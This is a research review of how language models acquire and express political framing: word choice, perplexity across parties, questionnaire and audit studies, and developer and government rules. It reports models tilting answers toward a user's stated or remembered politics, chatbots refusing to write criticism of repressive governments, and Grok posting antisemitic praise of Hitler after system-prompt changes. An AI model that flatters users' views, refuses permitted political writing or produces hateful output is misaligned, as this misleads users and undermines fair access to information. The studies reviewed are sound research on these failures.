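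For each sentence, the researchers divided the probability of the gender-neutral form by the total probability of all the forms in the set. If a model gave "congressperson" 0.02, "congressman" 0.05 and "congresswoman" 0.01, the gender-neutral share would be 0.02 / 0.08, or 25%. This calculation excludes the probability that a model gives to unrelated words, so it would have helped with the "financial" problem in the flinch study.

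When the prompt didn't mention language or gender, the models mostly chose gendered forms. The regression results of Watson and colleagues imply that the models typically chose gender-neutral nouns roughly 20% to 33% of the time. The GPT and Llama models used singular "they" about 2% to 8% of the time. Low shares of "they" are unsurprising for names such as Mary, but half the names didn't clearly indicate gender. The models seem to have learned the forms that prevail in their training text, where "he" and "she" are much more common than singular "they".

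In one experiment, the researchers asked a model for the best word to complete a sentence and added that the language should be "correct", "natural" or something similar. They compared its answers with its answers when asked to sound progressive or conservative, or to follow values linked to either side, such as inclusiveness or tradition.

Asking the model for correct or natural language had nearly the same effect on pronouns as asking it to sound conservative. The results for role nouns were mixed, perhaps because people of all political views now accept words such as "firefighter". When the prompts used values instead of political labels, "correct" language was closer to the conservative side in almost every case.

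Watson and colleagues interpret this as a conservative bias in what models treat as good English. But "closer" depends on how far the other prompts moved the answers. If a model used "they" 10% of the time when asked for correct language, 2% for traditional language and 60% for inclusive language, it would count as conservative even though it used "they" five times as often for correct language as for traditional language. The researchers attribute much of the result to the strong effect of the prompts about inclusiveness.

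The other experiment varied how much the prompt drew attention to wording. Most of the GPT and Llama models used gender-neutral forms more often after even a neutral reminder that there was a choice of words. Explicit requests for gender-inclusive language had very uneven effects. Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, used the singular "they" in about 4% of cases by default and only about 7% when asked for inclusive language. For text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model with preference training, the share rose from about 5% to 75%. Stating that the person used they/them pronouns raised the share to at least 80% in both models.

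The two models therefore had almost the same defaults, although only one had gone through preference training. This suggests only tentatively that post-training had mainly changed how the model responded to a request, because the two come from different developers and differ in much else. The three Flan-T5 models from Google, which also had instruction training, responded much less consistently. Still, the comparison shows why a model's stated principles are poor evidence of its habits, since an assistant may recommend inclusive language when asked and then write "he" in the next letter it drafts.

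The study has no reference corpus, so it cannot show whether the models use gendered forms more often than their training text does. It also tested models from 2024 and earlier, and current assistants may have different defaults.

### How predictable each party sounds

Word choice can also be measured in reverse, by giving a model text that politicians have written and checking how well it predicts their words. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, tested five base models and their five finished versions on party programmes and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages. Their main measure is perplexity. For a text of L tokens to which the model gives the probability P, it is

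perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) × log₂ P)

A perplexity of 18 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between 18 equally likely tokens. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B on speeches from the European Parliament between 2009 and 2011, in 21 languages:

| Group in the European Parliament | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| European United Left/Nordic Green Left | 19.7 | 22.7 |
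| Socialists and Democrats | 17.7 | 20.4 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 21.0 | 24.4 |
| Liberals and Democrats | 20.6 | 23.8 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy (Eurosceptic) | 17.9 | 20.5 |
| Members without a group | 21.7 | 25.2 |

These small differences per token add up over a sentence. At these rates, the base model gives a typical 20-token passage by a social democrat nearly 60 times the probability of one by a member without a group.

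The two large traditional groups were the most predictable, and the Greens were nearly as hard to predict as the Conservatives and Reformists, so predictability did not follow the left-right order. Lerner and Yvon describe the pattern as an advantage for established parties over smaller ones, but the small Eurosceptic group's speeches were almost as predictable as those of the two largest groups.

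Party programmes in ten languages gave a clearer result. In each language, the researchers ranked five families of parties by how predictable their programmes were to a model, from four points for the most predictable to zero for the least, so equal treatment would average two. Social democrats averaged between 3.0 and 3.3 points depending on the model, conservatives between 2.4 and 3.1, and nationalist and radical-right parties between 0.4 and 0.8. Liberals and parties further to the left scored in between.

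The European groups whose speeches had the highest perplexity also tended to receive the worst translations from the finished models. But perplexity doesn't show what a model would write by itself, or whether the model has copied the imbalances in its training text or amplified them. A model that had copied its training text perfectly would still predict a party's text less well if few people wrote like that party, or if the party had unusual subjects or a colourful speaking style. Lerner and Yvon made the programmes comparable in length across parties, but not in subject.

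For Qwen and Llama, the perplexities of the base and finished models had a correlation of 0.99 across the European groups. Lerner and Yvon conclude that the differences arise in pretraining and that post-training hardly affects them. The high correlation can be consistent with Rozado's finding that finished assistants lean further than base models, because perplexity averages over every token and most tokens in a speech are not contested. If post-training halved the probability of a contested term that appeared once in 1,000 tokens, perplexity would rise by less than 0.1%. The correlation could therefore stay at 0.99 even if an assistant's political vocabulary changed completely.

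### When a style guide changes the text

These measures take the training text as given, but rules for human writers partly shaped it. In April 2013 the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose reports many US newspapers reprint, stopped using the term "illegal immigrant". Colford announced the change in *‘Illegal immigrant’ no more*. The new stylebook entry allows "illegal" for an action but not for a person, except in essential direct quotes. It also bars "undocumented", which the AP had already rejected as imprecise because a person may have plenty of documents and lack only the ones needed for legal residence. The entry recommends phrases such as "living in the country without legal permission" instead.

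The Columbia Journalism Review reports that the Chicago Tribune, the Los Angeles Times and USA Today followed the AP in dropping "illegal immigrant" within weeks. But LexisNexis' *USA Today Drops the I-Word* (2013) reproduces a staff memo in which USA Today accepted "undocumented immigrant", which the AP did not.

Djourelova (2023), in *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, used the AP's decision to ban a term to study how a change of wording affects readers. Newspapers differ in how much AP material they print, so exposure to the new wording varied by county. *The power of word choice* (American Economic Association, 2023) reports that the term almost disappeared from AP reports, mostly because journalists stopped mentioning legal status directly. Outlets that relied more on the AP also used the term much less, especially left-leaning ones.

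Readers' opinions moved slightly in the same direction. In counties where reliance on the AP was one standard deviation higher, support for more border security fell by 0.8 percentage points after the ban, about 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Views on healthcare and gay marriage did not change, and Djourelova found no such effect for reliance on Reuters, which had not changed its wording at the time. These results make a general shift in local politics an unlikely explanation.

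Language models trained after 2013 learn from these articles and from the many pages that copy or quote them. Each article without the old term makes a model slightly less likely to use it in news writing. The model learns from the effect of the AP's rule on the text without ever being given the rule. The same is true of Russia's ban on calling the war in Ukraine a war, although American editors were free to ignore the AP.

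The details of the AP's rule can help identify its influence. A model that had mainly absorbed AP style would avoid both "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented immigrants", and would often leave out legal status. If it regularly writes "undocumented", it must have picked that up elsewhere, perhaps from newspapers with USA Today's policy or in post-training. The odds ratio from the invented example would not detect the AP's influence, because it compares the two terms with each other and leaves out texts that use neither. Scores for overall vocabulary can also fail to detect it. An index that compared AP reports with the language of the two parties in Congress did not change with the ban.

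The effect of one style guide on a model is unclear. Articles from before 2013 remain online, and later articles still contain the old term in quotations. The 94 large news sites that Ceron and colleagues looked for supplied only about 1.3% of the documents in OLMo 3's main pretraining set, though their share of the pages about immigration is probably higher. A direct test would be to train one model on news from before April 2013 and another on news from after it, then compare the probabilities they give to each term.

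Models also influence the language of the news. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* reports that words GPT-4.1 overused became more common in real news articles over time, while comparable words it did not overuse showed no such rise. Journalists may be using chatbots to write, or picking up the words from what they read. Either way, a preference that one model acquired in training can enter the text the next model learns from.

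## Questionnaires and audits of what chatbots say about politics

Researchers have used two main designs to study which side of an issue a model takes, which its word choice does not show. In a questionnaire, the model chooses among a few fixed answers to a statement such as "all authority should be questioned". In an audit of free writing, the model answers a question or writes a text in its own words, and people or an LLM then score the result.

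Questionnaires and audits usually test finished assistants, so they rarely show where a political lean came from. But they can show whether developers with different politics produce models with different leans, and how much a model's answers depend on who is asking. Both findings matter for deciding whether a model absorbed its lean.

### Why fixed answers are fragile

The Political Compass has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 papers that had used it on language models by February 2024. Ten of them had pressed the model to pick an answer, for example by adding "please choose one of the following".

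Röttger and colleagues gave the same statements and options to ten models without forcing them to choose. Three of the four GPT models never picked an option. Even the model that picked one most often, a version of Mistral 7B, didn't pick one about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 answers that picked no option, 63 argued for both sides and only 6 were refusals. Forcing a choice therefore hides how the models usually answered when they were free not to choose.

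The kind of pressure also affected the responses. When prompts added that the user would otherwise lose their job, or that the user's grandmother would die, some models complied more often, while the Llama 2 models mostly stopped giving valid answers.

Small differences in the prompt's wording also changed the scores. When asked how it "perceives" each statement, GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale, where negative numbers mean left-wing, and −1.9 on the social scale, where they mean libertarian. When told to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. That gap is larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements.

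The direction of the models' political lean was more stable than its size. GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* defends the test by citing evidence that models lean the same way on many different questionnaires. Fixed questions also help track changes from year to year. The think tank Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, had changed much as politics in Washington shifted.

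A stable score may still not predict what a model does. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established psychological tests of sexism, racism and morality, then compared the scores with the models' behaviour on practical tasks. In the sexism task, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words. In the racism task, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race.

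Rephrasing the test items changed the answers little, but reversing the order of the options changed them much more in some models. Scores on all three tests failed to match the models' behaviour. For sexism and racism the correlation was negative, so models that scored as less prejudiced tended to behave in a more prejudiced way.

A plausible reason is that post-training can easily teach a model to reject questionnaire items such as the statement that women "seek to gain power by getting control over men". A request for a reference letter doesn't look like a test, so the model may reproduce patterns from its training text. But 17 models is a small sample for a correlation, several belong to the same families, and a different task might have given a different result.

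### Two audits with opposite headlines

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested the models behind several chatbots by asking for short written answers. Schaul (2026) reports in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. The questions came from the Hoover Institution study of how readers perceive models' answers.

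Four months later, Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reported nearly the opposite result for Sweden. It summarises *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), which combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as an essay or a social media post, and worded each request neutrally, positively and negatively. Six models received 24,717 requests each, or 148,302 in all.

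| | Schaul | Bruinsma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Country and language | United States, English | Sweden, Swedish |
| Request | Answer a political question in at most 30 words | Write a text about a proposal, up to about 1,000 tokens |
| Scoring | A reporter marked left- and right-leaning arguments | An LLM judge marked support for or opposition to the proposal |
| OpenAI's model | Only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers | Mostly balanced on 77 of 107 proposals |
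| Gemini | Both sides in over 90% of answers | Mostly balanced on 43 |
| Claude | Both sides in 57% of answers | Mostly balanced on 31 |
| Grok | Most right-leaning answers of any model, but more left-leaning ones | Mostly balanced on 9 |

The Post's figure for Claude comes from the news site The Decoder. "Mostly balanced" means at least half of a model's texts on a proposal, under neutral wording, were neutral or gave both sides. The two audits used different versions of Claude, so the differing results in the rows don't contradict each other.

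OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the American audit and the most balanced in the Swedish one. Answer length could explain much of this, because 30 words leave room for little more than a verdict and a reason, while an essay can include objections. Anthropic made this point to the Post, saying that Claude normally has more space for context. But Gemini gave both sides in 30 words, so the limit does not rule out a balanced answer. OpenAI told the Post that it could not reproduce the results.

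The form of the request also affects what a model writes. A question about whether to keep the death penalty invites an answer, whereas many of the Swedish tasks call for a text about a proposal. Some of the "neutral" versions already favor one side. Bruinsma and colleagues give the example "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro". A model that follows this instruction will support the proposal.

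A model that went along with every proposal would end up in the middle of Swedish politics without having a centrist outlook, and the results show signs of this. No model opposed any of the 107 proposals in most of its neutrally worded texts, although the list included left-wing and right-wing ideas. On a scale from −2 (opposed) to 2 (in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 on introducing a third legal gender, 0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (a repeal that the right-wing Sweden Democrats fully support), and 0.63 on allowing prison sentences for children.

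### How a model comes out near the centre

To compare models with parties, Bruinsma and colleagues averaged each model's texts on each proposal. Grok's texts about a third legal gender included 11 that gave only arguments in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 only against. Its position was therefore

(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

The three refusals did not count. The parties' positions came from voting advice applications, which coded them as −2, −1, 1 or 2. The distance between a model and a party was the average gap between their positions on the 97 proposals.

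All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, at distances between 1.45 and 1.52. After correction for the number of comparisons, no model was statistically significantly closer to one party than to another.

This measure is biased towards cautious parties. If a model wrote balanced texts on everything and scored 0 throughout, its distance from a party would equal the average strength of that party's positions. The nearest party would therefore be the one with the fewest firm answers, whatever its politics. OpenAI's model comes fairly close to this case.

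The average also hides how much Grok differed from the other models. Grok was as close to the Social Democrats as to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party, but its positions correlated with those of the other models at only 0.63 on average, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for the rest. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored 1.22 and the others averaged −0.03. It was also further to the right than the others on deportation, criminal sentences and face veils.

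How left-wing a model's answers appear depends partly on the country. In the Post's test, OpenAI's model gave answers supporting single-payer healthcare and higher taxes on the wealthy. These positions are left-wing in the United States but would stand out much less in Sweden. The number of parties also matters. Bruinsma and colleagues note that a similar study in the American context placed all models closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, but with only two parties, there was no centre party for a model to be close to.

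Scoring can add its own slant. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models classify news articles, and the models often labelled neutral ones left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. The Swedish study avoided part of this problem because its judge scored support for a proposal and did not have to decide what was left-wing, but Bruinsma and colleagues had not yet finished checking the judge against human coders. The Post's reporter scored answers by hand, and a language model agreed with those scores in 98% of cases, though short answers are easier to classify.

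Correctly labelled answers can also be misleading. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models with prompts about governments around the world. When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to advise against protesting if the government restricted speech. They usually cited the danger to protesters, not approval of the government, but counting the advice as a stance would make it look like support for repressive rulers. The models also refused requests for flyers and poems criticising such governments or their leaders more than twice as often as they did for freer countries, so an audit that drops refusals would miss the largest difference.

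In both audits, Grok was to the right of the other models, which fits Musk's stated aims, but in the Post's test it still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones. Arya, a model that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Neither company would have wanted this, so the lean probably came from something the models share with their competitors. The Decoder suggests that Grok was trained on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their answers. Absorbing a lean from the web would produce this pattern, but so would absorbing it from another company's post-trained chatbot, whose answers may reflect that company's written rules.

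### The developer's region and the language of the question

Models can also differ on dimensions other than left and right. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures rather than answer political questions. They used prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden" in the six official languages of the United Nations. In a new conversation, each model then read its own description and rated how the writer seemed to feel about the person, from "very negative" to "very positive".

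The researchers tagged each figure with positions, such as support for the European Union or opposition to the Chinese state, and averaged the ratings for each of 61 tags. The models differed most along a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Models from Western companies rated figures associated with human rights, equality and minorities more positively, while models from Russian companies gave higher ratings to figures who favoured Russia or the Soviet Union.

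The gap was wider still when each model was asked in the language of its home region. American models asked in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models asked in Chinese did. The Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably.

The word "creators" in the title suggests that developers put these views into their models. The study's design cannot show that, because companies in one region also tend to share training text, raters and laws. The ratings are also hard to compare because each model judged its own descriptions. A Chinese model and an American one could write the same sentence about an activist and rate its tone differently.

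*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages to separate the influence of the model from that of the language. The tests covered 14 topics, including gender, immigration and democracy. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request.

The researchers converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then trained a simple classifier to tell that model's passages for the position from those against it. The neutral point is the classifier's average score on the neutral passages. It is near 1 if they resemble the case for the position and near −1 if they resemble the case against. Because the model writes both extremes, nobody has to decide what a balanced text looks like.

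Language explained 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral point, while the choice of model explained 12%. No language was consistently more conservative than another across topics. The 11 models also shared much of the pattern, and the average of ten models predicted the eleventh's results with a correlation of 0.61.

This pattern would be expected if all developers train on much the same web pages in each language and those pages differ in outlook from one language to another. Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama supports part of this explanation, since Chinese state text shifted the model's answers mainly in Chinese. But all 11 models received the same translated prompts, so an oddly worded translation would also have shifted their answers together. Amayuelas and colleagues found no link beyond chance between the pattern and measures of cultural values, which makes it harder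 to interpret the results as a model taking on each society's outlook.

The systematic part of the variation was also small. About 88% of the total came from differences among the ten prompts for the same model, language and topic, so an audit with one prompt per topic mostly measures the effect of that prompt. The differences among prompts were just as large when the software always chose the most likely token.

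Their finding that the model matters little may be compatible with Buyl and colleagues' regional differences, because the neutral point only places a model between its own two extremes. A Chinese model and an American model could have identical neutral points even if the Chinese model's cases for and against democracy were both friendlier to the government. Buyl and colleagues also included models from Russia and the Arab world, where they found some of the largest differences.

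### When the answer depends on the person asking

Prompt wording has a large effect on models' answers, possibly because models follow political signals from the user. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues designed a test called POLI-SHIFT to measure this. They made three changes to questions on ten topics, such as gun control, abortion and the war in Gaza, in the United States, Britain and Australia. Not every topic applied in every country, so there were 23 combinations of topic and country. One of the changes, swapping a contested term, could reverse the side a model supported.

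Macmillan-Scott and colleagues took their standard questions from national election surveys. They then tested:

- contested terms, where only the wording associated with a side changed
- premises, such as a mention of pressure on public services or of economic growth before a question about immigration
- descriptions of the user, which varied political ideology, race, gender, age and education across 2,700 profiles

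Ten models answered the first two kinds of question, both by choosing from five options and in free text. Three LLM judges scored the free-text answers. The researchers placed all answers on a five-point scale from one side of the issue to the other. Contested terms shifted the answers by 0.74 points on average, and premises shifted them by 1.14. Every model's answers shifted toward the side the wording favored.

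| How often the contested term reversed the side supported | Five options | Free text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models with downloadable weights | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed commercial models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

These reversals depended heavily on the format, so questionnaires exaggerate how often a user would see one. The free-text figure for the downloadable models also varied with the judge, from 7.8% to 20.5%. Among the closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna accounted for most of the reversals. Its answers changed sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, compared with less than 1% for each of the models from Anthropic and Google. The average shift was smallest for immigration, the usual textbook example of contested terms, at 0.28 points, and largest for Gaza, at 1.10 points.

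The effect of premises is harder to interpret. In the multiple-choice version, a model rated its agreement with a statement from each side. Someone can consistently believe that immigration strains public services and that it helps the economy. A model that agreed with both statements would appear to have changed sides, even though its answers were consistent. In free text, an answer that discusses the premise may simply be relevant to the question.

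The clearest evidence of agreement came from changing only the description of the user while keeping the question the same. Describing the user as liberal moved every model's answers one way, and describing the user as conservative moved them the other way. The gap between the two was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and up to 1.48 for the downloadable models. Describing the user's race, gender, age or education had little effect.

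These results cover only eight of the ten models. The researchers did not run this test on Falcon 3 because they had limited computing resources, and they left out Gemini, which gave usable answers to only 59% of the questions with a user description, and fewer when the user was conservative. *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs* had found a similar tendency in the much older ChatGPT-3.5. When the prompt gave the user's political affiliation, left-leaning users tended to get more positive statements about left-leaning figures.

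People rarely tell a chatbot whether they are liberal or conservative, but many chatbots now remember earlier conversations. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) tested how this memory affects ChatGPT's answers to political questions. In the last days before the 2026 US midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension. It asked the same political questions through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two LLM judges, which were not told which answers were personalised, scored them from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to 3 (favouring the Republican side).

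Asking twice in each setting was important because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting stays the same. Two answers with different memory settings differed by 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) more than two answers without memory did. With memory on, answers moved towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Sources and tone hardly changed, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised, which this report calls framing.

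This effect is much smaller than the one in POLI-SHIFT. If it is the same size for Democrats and Republicans, memory would move the answers they receive less than 0.2 points apart on a seven-point scale. An explicit label is a much stronger signal than scattered hints in old conversations, and questions about where candidates stand leave less room for opinion than questions about policy. The results are preliminary, and the audit may also understate personalisation, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

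Other work on elections is consistent with this but doesn't settle how large the effect is. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) reports that chatbots were "sensitive to steering" during the 2024 US campaign. *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* (Hsu) covers a later MIT project, whose researchers said it was too early to draw conclusions about systematic bias.

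### Two explanations behind one score

Agreement with the user is a serious alternative to absorption as an explanation for a chatbot's political answers, and an average score cannot distinguish the two. In a hypothetical example, model A supports a carbon tax at 0.5 on a scale from −2 to 2, whoever asks, while model B gives 1.5 to liberals and −0.5 to conservatives. If an audit includes equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, both models average 0.5. Model A may have absorbed its position from its training text, whereas model B may have learned to agree with users from raters who liked to hear their own views. An audit therefore has to vary the user's politics and report the spread of scores as well as the average.

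Even when a prompt leaves out all information about the user, a model may still infer who is likely to be asking, and the language of the question is a strong clue. A person who writes in Chinese probably lives in China or has ties to it. Some of the differences between languages that Buyl and colleagues and Amayuelas and colleagues found could therefore be agreement with a presumed user. A test could keep the question in Chinese but state that the user is a student in Toronto. If the answer moved most of the way to the English one, the model would be responding to its inference about the user.

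The two explanations can also combine. In POLI-SHIFT, wording from the "pro" side moved answers 0.74 points from those given to the survey questions, while wording from the other side moved them 0.23 points. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest that the effect of a signal may depend on the model's starting position. A model might follow users more readily towards views that its training already favours, but their design cannot confirm this.

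### What counts as neutral

An audit needs a reference point to measure a model's political lean, and public opinion is an obvious candidate. According to Schaul, the models from OpenAI and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades in Gallup's polls. By that standard, the answers were to the left of the American public. But the same answers would score differently in a country where most people oppose executions, and a model that always followed the majority would have to change its position whenever majority opinion changed.

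Expert opinion works better for the factual part of a question, such as how a tariff is likely to affect prices. It cannot settle how to weigh cheaper goods against jobs at home. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who worked on the Hoover Institution study, told the Post that most political questions require people to add their values to the facts. When a court ruling or a scientific consensus supplies the facts, a model that ignores them for the sake of balance makes an error, as in the cases of legal responsibility that Kryshtal tested.

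Researchers can test whether a model treats both sides of an issue equally without deciding which side is correct. They ask it for the strongest case on each side and compare the help it gives. Amayuelas and colleagues applied this test to 12,318 pairs of texts, and their LLM judge found 14.5% of the pairs uneven. Gender, immigration and climate change had the most uneven pairs, and the imbalance on these topics ran in the same direction in all 11 models. The overall figure depends on the judge, since the share of pairs rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% across three judges.

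But someone still has to decide which two sides deserve equal help. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, Gemini gave arguments for and against, while no other model gave arguments in favor. Many readers would consider Gemini's answer less neutral than a plain no, because it treats conquest as a normal policy option.

The remaining standard is how readers perceive the answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people in the Hoover Institution study saw nearly all models as left-leaning on 18 of 30 questions. They perceived OpenAI's models as four times as slanted as Google's. They could not reliably distinguish DeepSeek's from neutral, although a later DeepSeek model was among the most left-leaning in the Post's test. The Post used newer models and shorter answers,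 and counted arguments instead of asking readers, so any of these differences could explain the discrepancy.

Perceived neutrality has practical value, because people in the study trusted balanced answers more, but it is a poor guide to accuracy. Hall acknowledges that a correct statement may strike readers as biased, and that neutral answers can favour the status quo. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay about the same research, points out that the Trump administration demanded AI "free from ideological bias" without explaining how to define or measure such bias. Buyl and colleagues doubt that neutrality is possible at all. They cite the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who wants competing views to confront each other openly, and so they compare models with one another without calling any of them neutral.

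None of these standards can show whether a model absorbed its position from its training text. A model that copied that text perfectly could look biased by all four if the text overrepresents one side, while a model that looks neutral may differ greatly from its text because its developer trained it to give both sides. A test for absorption should compare the model with the text it learned from and with the same model before post-training, as Ceron and colleagues did for OLMo 3.

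## Written rules about framing and what they change

A chatbot may present both sides of an argument because its developer told it to. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published instructions of this kind, some of which concern individual words. Answers that match such an instruction are therefore poor evidence that the model absorbed a framing without explicit rules, while answers that contradict the instruction must have some other cause.

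### Instructions from the developers

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company wants Claude to handle political subjects. Claude should "adopt neutral terminology over politically-loaded terminology where possible", avoid volunteering political opinions, and describe each side's views in terms that side would accept. Anthropic put these instructions into the system prompt of its Claude.ai app. Companies that build their own products on Claude do not have to follow them.

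*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) gives the terminology rule in almost the same words, at least in the version online in May 2026. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce synthetic training data, so the rule can also reach a model through examples.

Anthropic also rewards Claude in training for answers that fit a set of written character traits. One is that nobody should be able to tell from an answer whether Claude is conservative or liberal. Another is that Claude should respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints. Anthropic has trained models on such traits since early 2024, and the traits it lists are only examples.

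OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The first draft, published in May 2024, reflected documentation that OpenAI (2024) had already been using internally. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) included sample answers that settle questions of wording. The approved answer to a question about ISIS calls the group a "designated terrorist organization" known for "brutal tactics". Much news writing describes ISIS in similar terms, so a model might have learned to give the same answer from training text alone. In another example, two answers quote the same antisemitic slogan. OpenAI approves the one that labels it as extremist propaganda and rejects the one that calls it common in the 1930s.

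On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision organised around five values. 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, reports that objectivity remains a strong default. Users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one because it guesses the user would like it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the ranking of instructions basically unchanged. Users can override some principles only explicitly, while context alone can override the weaker ones, called guidelines.

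Within days of this revision, the Center for Information Technology Policy found that ChatGPT's memory moved its answers slightly towards the user's party. This resembles the guessing that OpenAI's rule forbids, so the rule probably did not cause the slant. 林 also reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully meet the new Spec. Earlier models also fell short of their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025) used language models to judge how well 16 models followed published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation.

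Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions a new default on following relevant social norms. This makes it harder to distinguish following a rule from absorbing a framing, because a model has to learn the norms from its training. If the model applied this default to vocabulary, it would be following an explicit rule by using whichever name it had learned as normal.

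### Rules from governments

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. They require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values", and they prohibit content that incites subversion of the state. Providers must also give the people who label training data clear and specific written rules that comply with the Measures, and must explain those rules to regulators on request.

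A Chinese company with a public chatbot must therefore legally write labelling rules, although outsiders rarely see them. The Measures do not prescribe names for particular buildings or wars.

The US executive order of July 2025 on "woke AI" applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. It sets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements in a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This covers only intentional encoding, but a developer that trains on ordinary web pages may produce a model with a political lean without intending to.

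Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) points out that the order's own definition of bias favours the government's position on contested issues, including diversity programmes. The Office of Management and Budget's December 2025 guidance for agencies relies on contract terms and vendor documentation, and contains no list of approved words.

Fortune (2025) connected Anthropic's publicity about neutrality to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". The administration's executive order may explain the timing of that publicity but cannot explain where the character traits came from, since Anthropic had begun training on them more than a year earlier.

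### A change with a date

The clearest examples of a rule's effect come from xAI's chatbot Grok. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, reversed it, and began publishing Grok's prompts.

In early July, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Another line told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Days later, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims. The company later attributed the episode mainly to other instructions, active for about 16 hours, that told Grok to be blunt and to match the tone of the posts it answered. Someone relying on the published prompt would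 have known that an instruction had changed, but might have blamed the wrong one.

Because the prompts had been published, reporters at the New York Times could also test their effects more systematically. They put 41 political questions to Grok with different versions of its prompt and published the results in September 2025. Even a deliberate change to the prompt moved answers in different directions depending on the subject. By the version of 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy, while answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues.

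A change to a system prompt takes effect at once in every conversation that uses it, and undoing it should undo the effect, because the model's weights stay the same. An absorbed framing should remain when the system prompt is empty. It should also vary with the language and subject of the question, as the training text does, and change only when the developer trains the model again. Harrison reports that many models gave more neutral answers when researchers prompted them to. This shows that an instruction can override a model's default framing without removing it.

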